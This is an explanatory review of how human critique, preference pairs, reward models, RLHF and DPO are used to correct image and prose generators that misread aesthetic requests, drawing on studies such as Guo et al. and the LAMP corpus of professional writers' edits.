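# Correcting creative generative models with human critique

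## Aesthetic intent, misreading and training on human feedback

Generative models make pictures, prose, music and designs from written requests. They get most of their ability from imitating very large collections of existing work. Developers then usually train them further using people's judgements of their output. Correction by human critique is one use of this second round of training. It addresses output that is competent but misses the style, mood or meaning that the person asking wanted (their aesthetic intent). In a critique, a person comments on, marks or edits a work to show what is wrong with it, where, or how to change it. Most training on human judgement uses only a vote for the better of two outputs, with no reason attached.

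Suppose someone asks an image generator for a faded, badly lit snapshot of an off-season funfair that should feel desolate. The generator returns a crisp picture of a Ferris wheel at golden hour, with warm light on fresh paint. This picture is wrong for the request, even though it shows a funfair and plenty of people would choose it over the one the person had in mind.

The example is invented, but researchers have found this failure in real models. In *Position*, a paper on how aesthetic tuning narrows artistic range, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for poor lighting, low quality and bleak moods. The models with the most aesthetic tuning often returned conventionally attractive pictures anyway. A vision-language model did much of the judging, but the researchers found that its judgments agreed strongly with human ratings.

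### Misreading, poor execution and inability

The golden-hour picture is a misreading if the generator could have made the desolate snapshot but made something else. If the generator cannot make a convincing faded snapshot under any request, the fault is inability. Poor execution would instead produce a picture with grey light and a faded print, as requested, but with wheel spokes that don't meet and gibberish on the sign over the ticket booth.

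Telling these apart matters because they have different remedies. If a generator can already make the right picture, training can make it do so more often, but otherwise it needs new material to learn from.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on the Codex model, gives a useful set of sufficient conditions for calling a model misaligned with its user's intent: the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, it is capable of A, and it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A capability counts even if it appears only after careful prompting, or after fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used. When the researchers placed code with subtle bugs ahead of a new task, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after clean examples. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

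In the funfair example, the test is whether different wording or a little extra training gets the same generator to produce the bleak snapshot. If it does, and the generator can also tell a request for a bleak picture from a request for a pretty one, the golden-hour picture was a misreading. The Codex researchers noted that an unfamiliar input can throw a model off, so that it fails because it lacks the ability in that situation. They thought this unlikely in their case, since public code is full of bugs. It may be more of a concern for images, because people rarely write prompts that ask for a bad photograph, even if bad photographs are common. However, Guo and colleagues found that base models generally handled such requests better than versions of the same models with extra aesthetic tuning, which is hard to explain by inability.

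### From votes to a score

Training a generator to produce better work requires a way to measure quality, but nobody can write a quality such as "desolate" as a formula. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) treats training for such qualities as a distinct use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The generator is the learner, each addition to the unfinished work is an action, and the reward comes from a second model that imitates human judgement.

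The usual raw material is the preference pair: one request and two outputs, with a record of which output a person preferred. To turn such records into scores, most methods borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a person prefers output A to output B, and r_A and r_B are the outputs' scores. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 give the same probability because only the difference counts, and equal scores give 0.5.

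Nobody observes the scores, only the votes, so developers run the formula backwards. They train a reward model, a network that takes a request and an output and returns a score, until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a single pair in which a person preferred A it is

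loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where x is the request, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs given that request, and log is the natural logarithm. Training averages this over all pairs. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a vote for A gives a loss of about 0.37, and a vote for B, which the scores made improbable, gives about 1.17. The larger loss moves the scores further.

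For *ImageReward*, an early reward model for pictures, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank between four and nine images for each request, then split each ranking into pairs (nine images without ties yield 36). This produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 requests. Two annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted test choices about equally well. The Bradley–Terry model treats all such disagreement as chance variation around one shared score. It gives the same result for a 69 to 31 split whether everyone leans mildly towards A or a solid minority strongly prefers B.

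The reward model receives the request for a desolate funfair as input, so in principle it can learn that "desolate" calls for grey light. But if 69 in 100 voters prefer the golden-hour picture regardless of the request, the scores that best fit their votes will rate that picture 0.8 higher than the grey one.

### Training against the score, with a penalty for drift

Once a reward model exists, the generator makes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard aim, again as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is to

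maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score over requests x and the outputs y that the generator produces for them. π is the generator in training, π(y | x) is the probability that it produces y given request x, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over the outputs that π produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produced. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

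Training penalises drift from the starting generator because the reward model learned from outputs like that generator's, and its scores become unreliable on very different ones. The penalty also preserves variety, since the generator may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on preference scores alone in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the score kept rising after the pictures had begun to get worse.

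The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

π_best(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

π_best is the generator that does best on the objective, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for request x add up to one. The formula takes each output's old probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose the starting generator is fifty times more likely to answer the funfair request with the golden-hour picture than with the desolate one, and a good reward model scores the desolate one 0.8 higher. With β at 0.5, the odds shift by a factor of exp(1.6), about 5, so the golden-hour picture is still ten times more likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and the desolate picture becomes about sixty times more likely. (Both β values are illustrative.) A generator can therefore keep producing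 the wrong picture even when the reward model scores the right one higher, because the drift penalty is too strong.

The same formula suggests why this kind of training corrects misreadings better than inability. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. In the ideal case, training changes how likely a generator is to produce each work it can already make, but adds no new ones. Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and real training stops well short of the ideal, so the distinction between misreading and inability is less sharp in practice.

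Image generators are harder to train this way because most do not readily give a probability for a finished picture. They are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Xu and colleagues instead used the reward score to adjust the generator directly. Their method stops at a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 out of 40, predicts the finished picture from there, scores it, and adjusts the generator to raise the score. Before about step 30, the scores could not reliably separate good pictures from bad ones, and using only the last step made training unstable. To prevent overfitting, they mixed in the loss from the generator's original training, which works much like a drift penalty.

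### Direct preference optimisation

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a technical account of the field, lists three drawbacks of reinforcement learning: every update needs fresh samples from the current generator, developers must train and host several large models at once, and the process is unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

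It works by solving the formula for π_best the other way round, so that the score appears in terms of the generator:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_best(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the request. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same request, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the generator in training, π, in place of π_best, gives the DPO loss for a pair in which a person preferred A to B:

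loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[ π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ] − β · log[ π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ] )

At the start π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that A wins is 0.5. Training then raises the probability of A relative to B, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the generator still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a cruder version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. They tested the method on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. These are fairly practical kinds of text, so the results may not hold for poems or pictures.

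Diffusion-DPO, described in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), adapts DPO to pictures. Because the probability of a whole denoising run cannot practically be computed, the method minimises an upper bound on the loss, which it approximates with ordinary denoising errors. In effect, it adds noise to both pictures in a pair and compares how well the generator and its frozen copy predict that noise. Training improves the generator's predictions, relative to the frozen copy's, more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one.

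DPO trains a model differently from RLHF, but Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods of this family pursue the same objective with the same data. If the voters chose golden-hour lighting, DPO also makes it more likely.

### How far a human is in the loop

People often use "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" as a loose term for all of this. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it more narrowly as human teachers speeding up or improving a system's learning, whereas RLHF covers cases where no reward function exists and one has to come from people's preferences. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as part of the broader human-in-the-loop field, but concede that researchers do not agree on the terms.

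The phrase fits basic DPO badly, because DPO involves no reinforcement learning and people finish judging a fixed batch of outputs before the generator starts training on it. The accurate name is offline preference optimisation, which applies to several of the methods for correcting creative generators. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the split between online and offline training matters more in practice than the split between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, because a generator that trains on its own new outputs can move far from the data that people judged. Someone who wants to correct a misreading needs to know whether anyone looks at the generator's work again after it has started to change.

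### From rankings to reasons

Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" more narrowly than an artist would. In their survey it means an explicit evaluation of a single output, often just good or bad, and they class natural-language comments and corrected versions as separate kinds of feedback. A wider sense that includes both is more useful for creative work, because a remark that the light is too warm and a hand-darkened copy of the picture each give the generator's developers information that a verdict of good or bad leaves out.

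*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early system that learned from binary labels on images for simple prompts, such as two green dogs in a city. Its developers expected that richer feedback, such as rankings, would help with artistic or open-ended requests. ImageReward collected rankings later that year. Its annotators also rated each image for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the text, but the reward model's training loss used only the rankings. Xu and colleagues, who developed ImageReward, listed departure from "average or mainstream" aesthetic preference among the faults they wanted to fix. Following mainstream preference is a reasonable default when a request leaves the style open, but the funfair request is for exactly such a departure.

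At the end of 2023, *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* recorded some of the reasons behind annotators' judgements. Annotators marked points on an image where something looked implausible or failed to match the request, and each point stood for a small disc around it. They also marked the words of the request that the image had got wrong, and gave separate five-point scores for plausibility, match to the text, aesthetics and overall quality. On the funfair picture, an annotator could click on the sunlit sky and flag the word "desolate". These marks show where the picture fails and which part of the request it fails to match, but not how to fix it.

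More recent systems give reasons in words, but models write most of them. *RationalRewards* (2026) criticises most reward models for reducing a rich human judgement to a single unexplained score. It trains a judge model to write an assessment before scoring, and reports better image generation and editing than with scores alone. People supplied only the preferences. A model wrote the explanations afterwards, and a filter kept those consistent with the recorded choices, so an explanation can match a person's choice without being their reason for it.

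Ban and colleagues combined human votes, the older kind of feedback, with newer written criteria at a much larger scale. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes and added rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score each picture. Language models wrote the checklists, which contain about 182,000 questions on whether a picture shows what the request asked for. One safeguard checks for a drift towards photorealism, which the researchers had seen even when the request named a cartoon style. They had to notice this fault themselves and write a detector for it because votes don't record specific faults.

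## Checking that the model misread the request

Collecting critiques is slow and expensive, and the effort may be wasted if the generator never misread the request. When someone asks for a desolate funfair and gets a golden-hour picture, the request may have left out something important, or the generator may be unable to make a faded snapshot. Four checks help separate these cases. They require the person who asked, the generator, a copy of the generator from before preference tuning, and a reward model.

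### Testing the funfair picture

The person who made the request first writes down how the picture should look and feel, in words that someone else could check: overcast light, washed-out colour, a closed ride, no people. They then compare this list with the original request. If the list includes something the request left out, such as a print that looks thirty years old, the generator had no instruction to produce it, and adding it to the request is easier than training. Writing the list first also stops the person from changing the goal to match what the generator produces.

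They then reword the request in several ways and make a batch of pictures for each wording, because a single picture may be good or bad by luck. One wording might name the mood, another might describe only visible things (a flat grey sky, peeling paint), and another might name the equipment, such as a cheap disposable camera. It helps to mention the mood more than once. Guo and colleagues found that a heavily tuned image generator usually produced neutral or even happy faces when an otherwise neutral prompt mentioned a negative emotion in only one place.

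If some wording reliably produces the desolate funfair, the generator is capable of making it. Asking for a cheerful funfair as well tests whether the generator can tell the two requests apart. If both produce much the same pictures, it may lack that ability, and the error may then not meet the Codex researchers' conditions for misalignment, which require it.

A model that fails under every wording may still be able to make the picture. Negative guidance, which steers a picture away from qualities the user lists, can produce results that ordinary prompts don't. Guo and colleagues used it to get deliberately unattractive pictures from the Flux family of generators, and some of these were better than those from the best generator in their tests, though the method needed careful tuning. For the funfair, the list might contain golden light, vivid colour and fresh paint. Inability becomes the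 likely explanation only if both this and a little extra training on bleak snapshots fail.

The next check is to give the same prompts to the version of the model from before preference tuning. If the older version makes an acceptable picture 12 times in 20 and the tuned one 3 times in 20 (invented figures), preference tuning has made the model less likely to produce pictures it could already make. If both succeed 3 times in 20, the bias towards pretty pictures probably comes from the original training data, although critiques may still help because the model can sometimes make the right picture. Outsiders usually can't run this check on a commercial generator because they can only use the finished version.

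The last check concerns the reward model. Take one good grey picture and one golden-hour picture, and score both against the desolate request and against a plain request for a funfair. With r(x, y) again standing for the score of output y given request x, the four scores give two margins:

m(desolate) = r(desolate, grey) − r(desolate, golden)

m(plain) = r(plain, grey) − r(plain, golden)

If m(desolate) is positive, the reward model ranks the pictures correctly and the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in too strong a penalty for drift. If it is negative, training against this reward model will make the misreading worse, and m(plain) helps explain why the margin is negative. If m(plain) is −3 and m(desolate) is −1, asking for desolation raised the margin by two points, which was not enough to overcome the three-point lead the golden picture had from its general attractiveness. If both margins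 are −3, the request did not change the margin.

### Ten generators and 300 unattractive requests

Guo and colleagues ran a large version of these checks. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and had a vision-language model rewrite them. Each rewrite asked for two to four of 12 normally undesirable traits, such as poor lighting, unclear detail or negative emotion. The trait descriptions came from the low end of a rating guide that human annotators had used. For each pair of captions, ten generators each made one picture from the original and one from the rewrite.

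A large vision-language model then judged which picture better matched the rewritten caption. The test is lenient because even a small advantage for the picture made from the rewritten caption counts as success. The table gives each generator's success rate and its average scores for both kinds of picture from HPSv3, a reward model for human preference. Both scores use the original caption, so they measure conventional quality. A low score in the last column means the generator made a conventionally poor picture, as asked. The ordinary-picture scores were calculated from the reported averages and differences.

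| Generator | Further tuning | Success rate | HPSv3, ordinary picture | HPSv3, picture meant to be unattractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | none added | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | mainly aesthetics | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | following complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | one team's own taste | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | none added | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | aesthetics | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
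| SD3.5M | none added | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | following prompts | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | aesthetics | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | undisclosed | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev trained further on an aesthetic reward and a measure of prompt match. In 64% of cases, its attempt at an unattractive picture matched the rewritten caption no better than its ordinary picture did. DanceFlux did worse than Flux Dev on this comparison, and Playground did worse than SDXL by a smaller margin. Both differences are statistically very clear.

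The result for SD3.5M-PickScore is less clear. Its success rate was not significantly lower than its base model's, but when asked for unattractive pictures, it produced ones that scored about four points higher for conventional quality. It seems to have followed the requests about as often as the base model, but less fully.

Aesthetic tuning doesn't always do this damage. Flux Krea was also tuned, to the taste of the team that made it, and it did best in its family. But it started from a rawer model than Flux Dev, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it did better because of the taste it was tuned to or the model it started from.

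The AI judge decided every success, so its accuracy matters. Guo and colleagues checked it against 18 people on 40 images. With ties counted as failures, as in the table, the judge matched the human answer 85% of the time. They removed images that might upset people, so the check is weakest for bleak moods like the funfair's. All ten generators date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

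A further experiment tested whether the tuned generators failed only because they lacked a suitable starting point. The researchers had Flux Krea and DanceFlux redraw unattractive pictures that Nano Banana had made successfully, again using the rewritten caption. HPSv3 scores rose by 2.2 points with Flux Krea and 3.1 with DanceFlux, so DanceFlux made the pictures more attractive even when it started from an example of the target. But Flux Krea's scores rose too, so some of the change may come from redrawing itself.

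### When the reward favours the wrong picture

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, HPSv3 scored a picture that ignored the request at 11.56 and the one that followed it at 0.17. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of about 3, so the correct picture scored about four standard deviations below that average.

This was not an isolated case. Given a rewritten caption and both pictures, HPSv3 gave the higher score to the better match only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its predecessor HPSv2.1 did so 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP and CLIP, which measure how well a picture fits a text and have no preference tuning, reached 97% and 91%. Several of the reward models are based on these two, so the requests were probably not too complicated for models of that kind. A vision-language model again supplied the right answers,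 and it usually chose the unattractive picture, so a scorer that favoured unattractive pictures regardless of the request would also have done well. This makes the results for BLIP and CLIP somewhat less impressive, but HPSv3 still preferred the worse match most of the time.

The generators show the same pattern. The success rate fell sharply for DanceFlux, which was trained with HPSv2.1, a reward that was barely better than chance on these requests. It fell only slightly for SD3.5M-PickScore, whose reward, PickScore, usually ranked the pictures correctly. Two generators are too few to establish a rule, but the results are what we would expect if the reward causes the misreading.

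The test most similar to the funfair example involves emotions. The researchers generated a happy picture and edited it into sad, angry and fearful versions, trying to keep everything else the same. They scored the pictures against prompts that asked for the negative emotion. With HPSv3, the correct picture scored higher in 44% of cases for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. With BLIP, the figures were 95%, 79% and 96%. The pictures share their subject and composition, so differences in these are unlikely to explain HPSv3's errors.

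The researchers also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even though the prompt for the Matisse asked for Fauvism, a movement known for unnatural colour that grew out of that painting. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection received much lower scores than AI-generated pictures, and some reward models ranked them below images from early generators such as DALL-E mini.

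Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models were built with AI-generated images in mind, but argue that low scores will discourage these styles whatever the cause. This is a fair point about the effect of training on such scores, but the artworks are weaker evidence that the reward models disregard a request, because most of the captions described only the picture's contents. A caption that mentions a figure on a bridge doesn't indicate that the distortion is intentional.

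### Common taste and the person who asked

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning serves an imaginary person with everyone's averaged taste, at the expense of what the actual user requested. They compare it to a sorting machine that throws out sour pineapples even when the customer ordered a sour one. They suggest that developers may favour attractive, cheerful output to protect their own reputations. They call the effect a form of ideological "censorship", though probably an unintended one. Their experiments measure what the models do and can't show why developers tuned them that way.

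A default towards common taste arguably serves most requests. Someone who types only "a funfair" would probably be annoyed to get a badly lit snapshot. Common taste can also differ from expert taste without being a mistake. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing master's programmes, and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI version. A developer whose product is for the general public has some reason to follow the public's taste.

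The scores in the table allow a rough test of both positions. DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev on conventional quality, by 1.7 points for ordinary requests and 3.7 for unattractive ones. For SD3.5M-PickScore, the gains were 1.7 and 4.1. In both cases, tuning had more than twice as much effect on the pictures that should have stayed unattractive. This may be partly because ordinary pictures had less room to improve, though Playground gained about equally on both kinds. The benefit for ordinary requests may also be smaller than it looks, since HPSv3 is related to the reward used to train DanceFlux and people may not see the same improvement.

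Nano Banana shows that the two goals are compatible. Its ordinary pictures scored about as well as Flux Dev's, yet its average fell to 2.7 when the caption specified flaws. The reply therefore justifies a default only for requests that leave the style open. Guo and colleagues' broader claim is too strong if it means that any tuning towards common taste necessarily overrides the user. But the claim describes DanceFlux well, and HPSv3 would push a generator in the same direction.

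### What professional writers changed

For prose, the most detailed evidence comes from writers who corrected model output by hand. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). They turned published paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction into writing instructions and gave these to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen professional writers then made 8,035 edits to the 1,057 resulting paragraphs.

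The categories for these edits also came from writers. In an earlier round, eight writers, three of whom also took part in the main study, marked faults in 200 paragraphs using their own labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues merged the roughly 50 labels into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four of the eight had contributed to it. During the main study, the writers used the "other" option for just 10 edits.

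The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it. After adjustment for harsh and lenient scorers, all three models averaged about 4.5 for fiction. For non-fiction, GPT-4o and Claude averaged 5.2 and Llama averaged 5.0, not a significant difference. The faults were also similar across the models. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs.

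The writers agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the overlap between their marked passages averaged 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The average fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. In one paragraph, all three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, and the third called it redundant exposition and deleted it. The professional copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), who marked faults in news articles and answers to questions, also disagreed mostly about how to label faults. A writer's mark on a passage is therefore firmer evidence of a fault than the label attached to it.

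### Misreadings and bad habits in prose

A bad habit is a fault that recurs whatever the request. One kind is the verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency alone doesn't make something a tic, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance is sometimes appropriate.

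A model's habit can also cause a misreading when the request rules it out. Suppose someone asks for a spare paragraph about the closed funfair, with the sadness left unspoken, and the model ends by explaining that all joy fades. If the model ends every story this way, the ending is a habit, but it is also a misreading here if the model could have stopped a sentence earlier.

The LAMP prompts make this distinction possible because they told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to use simplicity and subtext. The last column of the table applies the distinction to the seven categories. The four most common categories accounted for 83% of the edits.

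| Fault | What the writers corrected | Share of edits | Likely kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, unclear pronouns, stock phrases | 28% | Poor execution; habit where the same phrase recurs |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on or badly connected sentences | 20% | Poor execution |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Explanation of what the reader can infer | 18% | Habit, and a misreading of the request for subtext |
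| Cliché | Overused images and phrases | 17% | Habit, and a misreading of the ban on clichés |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | part of the other 17% | Habit, and a misreading of the ban on ornament |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities in place of particular details | part of the other 17% | Unclear, since the instructions supplied few details |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between tenses | part of the other 17% | Poor execution |

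To call a fault a misreading, we must also show that the model could have avoided it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with automatic editing provides some evidence. A model marked faults in its own paragraph, then rewrote those passages using 25 example edits from writers. Twelve of the professional writers ranked the result against the original paragraph and a version that another writer had edited. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were about 1.5 for the writer's edit, 1.99 for the model's and about 2.5 for the original. The models could therefore improve on their first paragraphs, though not as much as the writers could.

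Giving the model the passages a writer had marked did not improve its rank, which suggests that it had trouble rewriting faults rather than finding them. The models were good at simplifying purple prose, so that fault looks most like a misreading of the request. They could also delete an unnecessary explanation at the end of a sentence. But when a longer passage gave away the subtext, their edits often differed from the writers', so over-explaining may partly reflect a lack of ability.

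Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study of imitation raises the same issue. Expert judges mostly rejected the prompted models' writing, but after the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the same judges preferred their writing to that of human writers in 62% of comparisons. By the Codex researchers' standard, a model already had an ability if it appears after comparatively little fine-tuning. But the books also gave the models new examples of each author's style, so we can't tell from this result whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

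Edits are not a perfect guide to the request either. About 30% of the LAMP edits that were not deletions changed the meaning of the passage, according to an automatic similarity measure with a rather arbitrary cut-off. One writer replaced a vague line about unsaid words with the fact that a character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The new line is more specific and probably better, but nothing in the original passage implied it. Such an edit reflects the writer's own idea for the story as well as a fault in the model's work.

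### Whether newer models have the same faults

The LAMP models date from 2024, and several of the habits have since changed. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human stories with about 50,000 by five later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories, against 52% of the human ones. The models' plots were also tidier, and 79% had no subplots, against 57% of the human ones. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, scored these features, though its scores closely matched people's on a sample of 240 judgements. The prompts gave premises drawn from published stories, so the over-explaining looks like a habit rather than a misreading of a particular instruction.

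Russell and colleagues also applied LAMP-style automatic edits, which removed clichés and ornate phrases, to 278 stories by Gemini. A classifier that used only narrative choices scored 95.5 out of 100 at separating the stories from human ones before the edits and 93.9 after, so the edits had barely changed how the stories were built.

Over-explaining also shows up in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did relatively poorly on an automated test of whether exposition is needed where it appears. The researchers were comparing them with their own model, which did better.

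More recent models differ from one another more than the LAMP models seemed to. In *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI prose style flagged 98.8% of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.2% by GPT-6 Astra, but only 41.2% by Claude Opus 5 and 17.2% by Claude Fable 5.1. The detector measures how recognisable the prose is as AI writing, and a recognisable story may still be good. A low rate also doesn't mean that the model writes like a person, because another detector, Pangram 4, flagged at least 99% of the stories from each of the four models. Their prose probably still has regularities that the style detector misses.

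New habits can also replace old ones, so a list of a model's faults can quickly go out of date. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks the stock contrast "X rather than Y" in scientific papers revised by models. The phrase was rare in GPT-4o's versions and frequent in GPT-6 Sol's, and three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper. This evidence comes from scientific prose, which is very different from fiction.

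Wu and colleagues searched for evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. It is therefore unclear whether professional writers would still rate the leading models about equally, or which of the seven faults they would correct most often. Anyone who wants to correct a current model needs new edits of that model's prose.

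## Choosing between votes, comments, marks and edits

Once the checks point to a misreading, the next step is to decide what to ask the critics for. Comments, marks and edits take longer than a vote between two outputs, which takes seconds, but they convey more. Developers can turn them into preference pairs too, so critique works with standard preference-based fine-tuning. These pairs differ from voted pairs in where the preferred work comes from and how it differs from the rejected work.

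### A vote between two misreadings

Suppose someone asks for a picture of a desolate funfair, and the model generates two. Picture A shows an almost empty Ferris wheel at golden hour. Picture B shows a crowded carousel at dusk, with freshly painted horses and warm bulbs. Neither is what the person meant, but they have to choose, and they pick A because it has fewer people in it.

A simple reward model that learns from this vote might rate three features of a picture from 0 to 1, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results. Real reward models use far more features, which they learn themselves. The table gives invented values for both pictures and for a version of A that the person edited by hand to look grey and worn.

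| Picture | Warm light | Fresh paint | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Ferris wheel at golden hour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B, carousel at dusk | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A after the edit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the Bradley–Terry loss, one training step changes the weight on each feature by

change = η · (1 − P) · (value in the preferred picture − value in the rejected one)

where η is the step size and P is the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice before the step. If all the weights start at zero, P is 0.5. With η at 1, the vote for A changes the weight on crowds by −0.3, which is right for this request. It also changes the weight on warm light by +0.05, which is wrong. The weight on fresh paint doesn't move at all, because both pictures have the same amount of it.

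If the edited picture is treated as preferred and the original A as rejected, the weight on warm light changes by −0.4 and the weight on fresh paint by −0.3. The weight on the crowd doesn't change, because the crowd is the same in both pictures. Like the vote, this pair carries a single label, "the first is better". But the two pictures differ only where the person changed something, so the label adjusts the weights of the features that were wrong.

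More votes would average out chance results like the +0.05, as long as some of the pictures were grey. If the generator makes only glossy pictures, voters can't choose one without gloss.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit of information. If one outcome has probability p, the average content is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

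bits. This equals 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and falls as the vote becomes predictable. For someone who picks the brighter picture nine times in ten, it is about 0.47. By comparison, a click on a picture divided into a grid of 32 by 32 cells can carry up to 10 bits, because there are 1,024 cells to choose from. Not all of that will be useful, but a vote has no room for a location at all.

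The less often the generator gets the request right, the more often voters must choose between two misreadings. In the earlier example, the tuned generator made an acceptable picture 3 times in 20, so two random pictures from it are both wrong about 72% of the time (0.85²). If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, both are wrong 98% of the time. A "neither" button would spare voters the false choice, but it wouldn't show what the generator should do instead.

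Voters also can't choose a picture that nobody has made. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* that this matters especially for design, where excellent work is often unusual and unlikely to appear in a model's typical output.

On picture A, the three kinds of critique would each add something:

- A comment such as "the light is too warm, and it should look as if nobody has been here for months" gives a direction and a reason. The reason could apply to other pictures too. But someone, or some model, has to work out what the comment means for this picture.
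- A marked region, perhaps a box around the sky with the note "overcast", gives the location. This suits the sky and the paintwork better than it suits desolation, which depends on the whole picture.
- An edit gives the amount: how grey the sky should be and how faded the colours. It can also produce a picture that the generator never would. It doesn't give reasons, and it may include the critic's own ideas, as many of the LAMP writers' edits did.

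Whether people can make edits also depends on the medium. Anyone who can write can edit a paragraph, but making a sunlit funfair look convincingly overcast takes skill with image software.

### Twenty-one designers and four ways to respond

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared all four forms on app screens. They gave a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, about 200 short descriptions of screens, and it wrote web code for 32 screens per description. UIClip, an existing model that scores interface designs, then picked the best eight for each description, so that designers wouldn't waste time on obvious failures.

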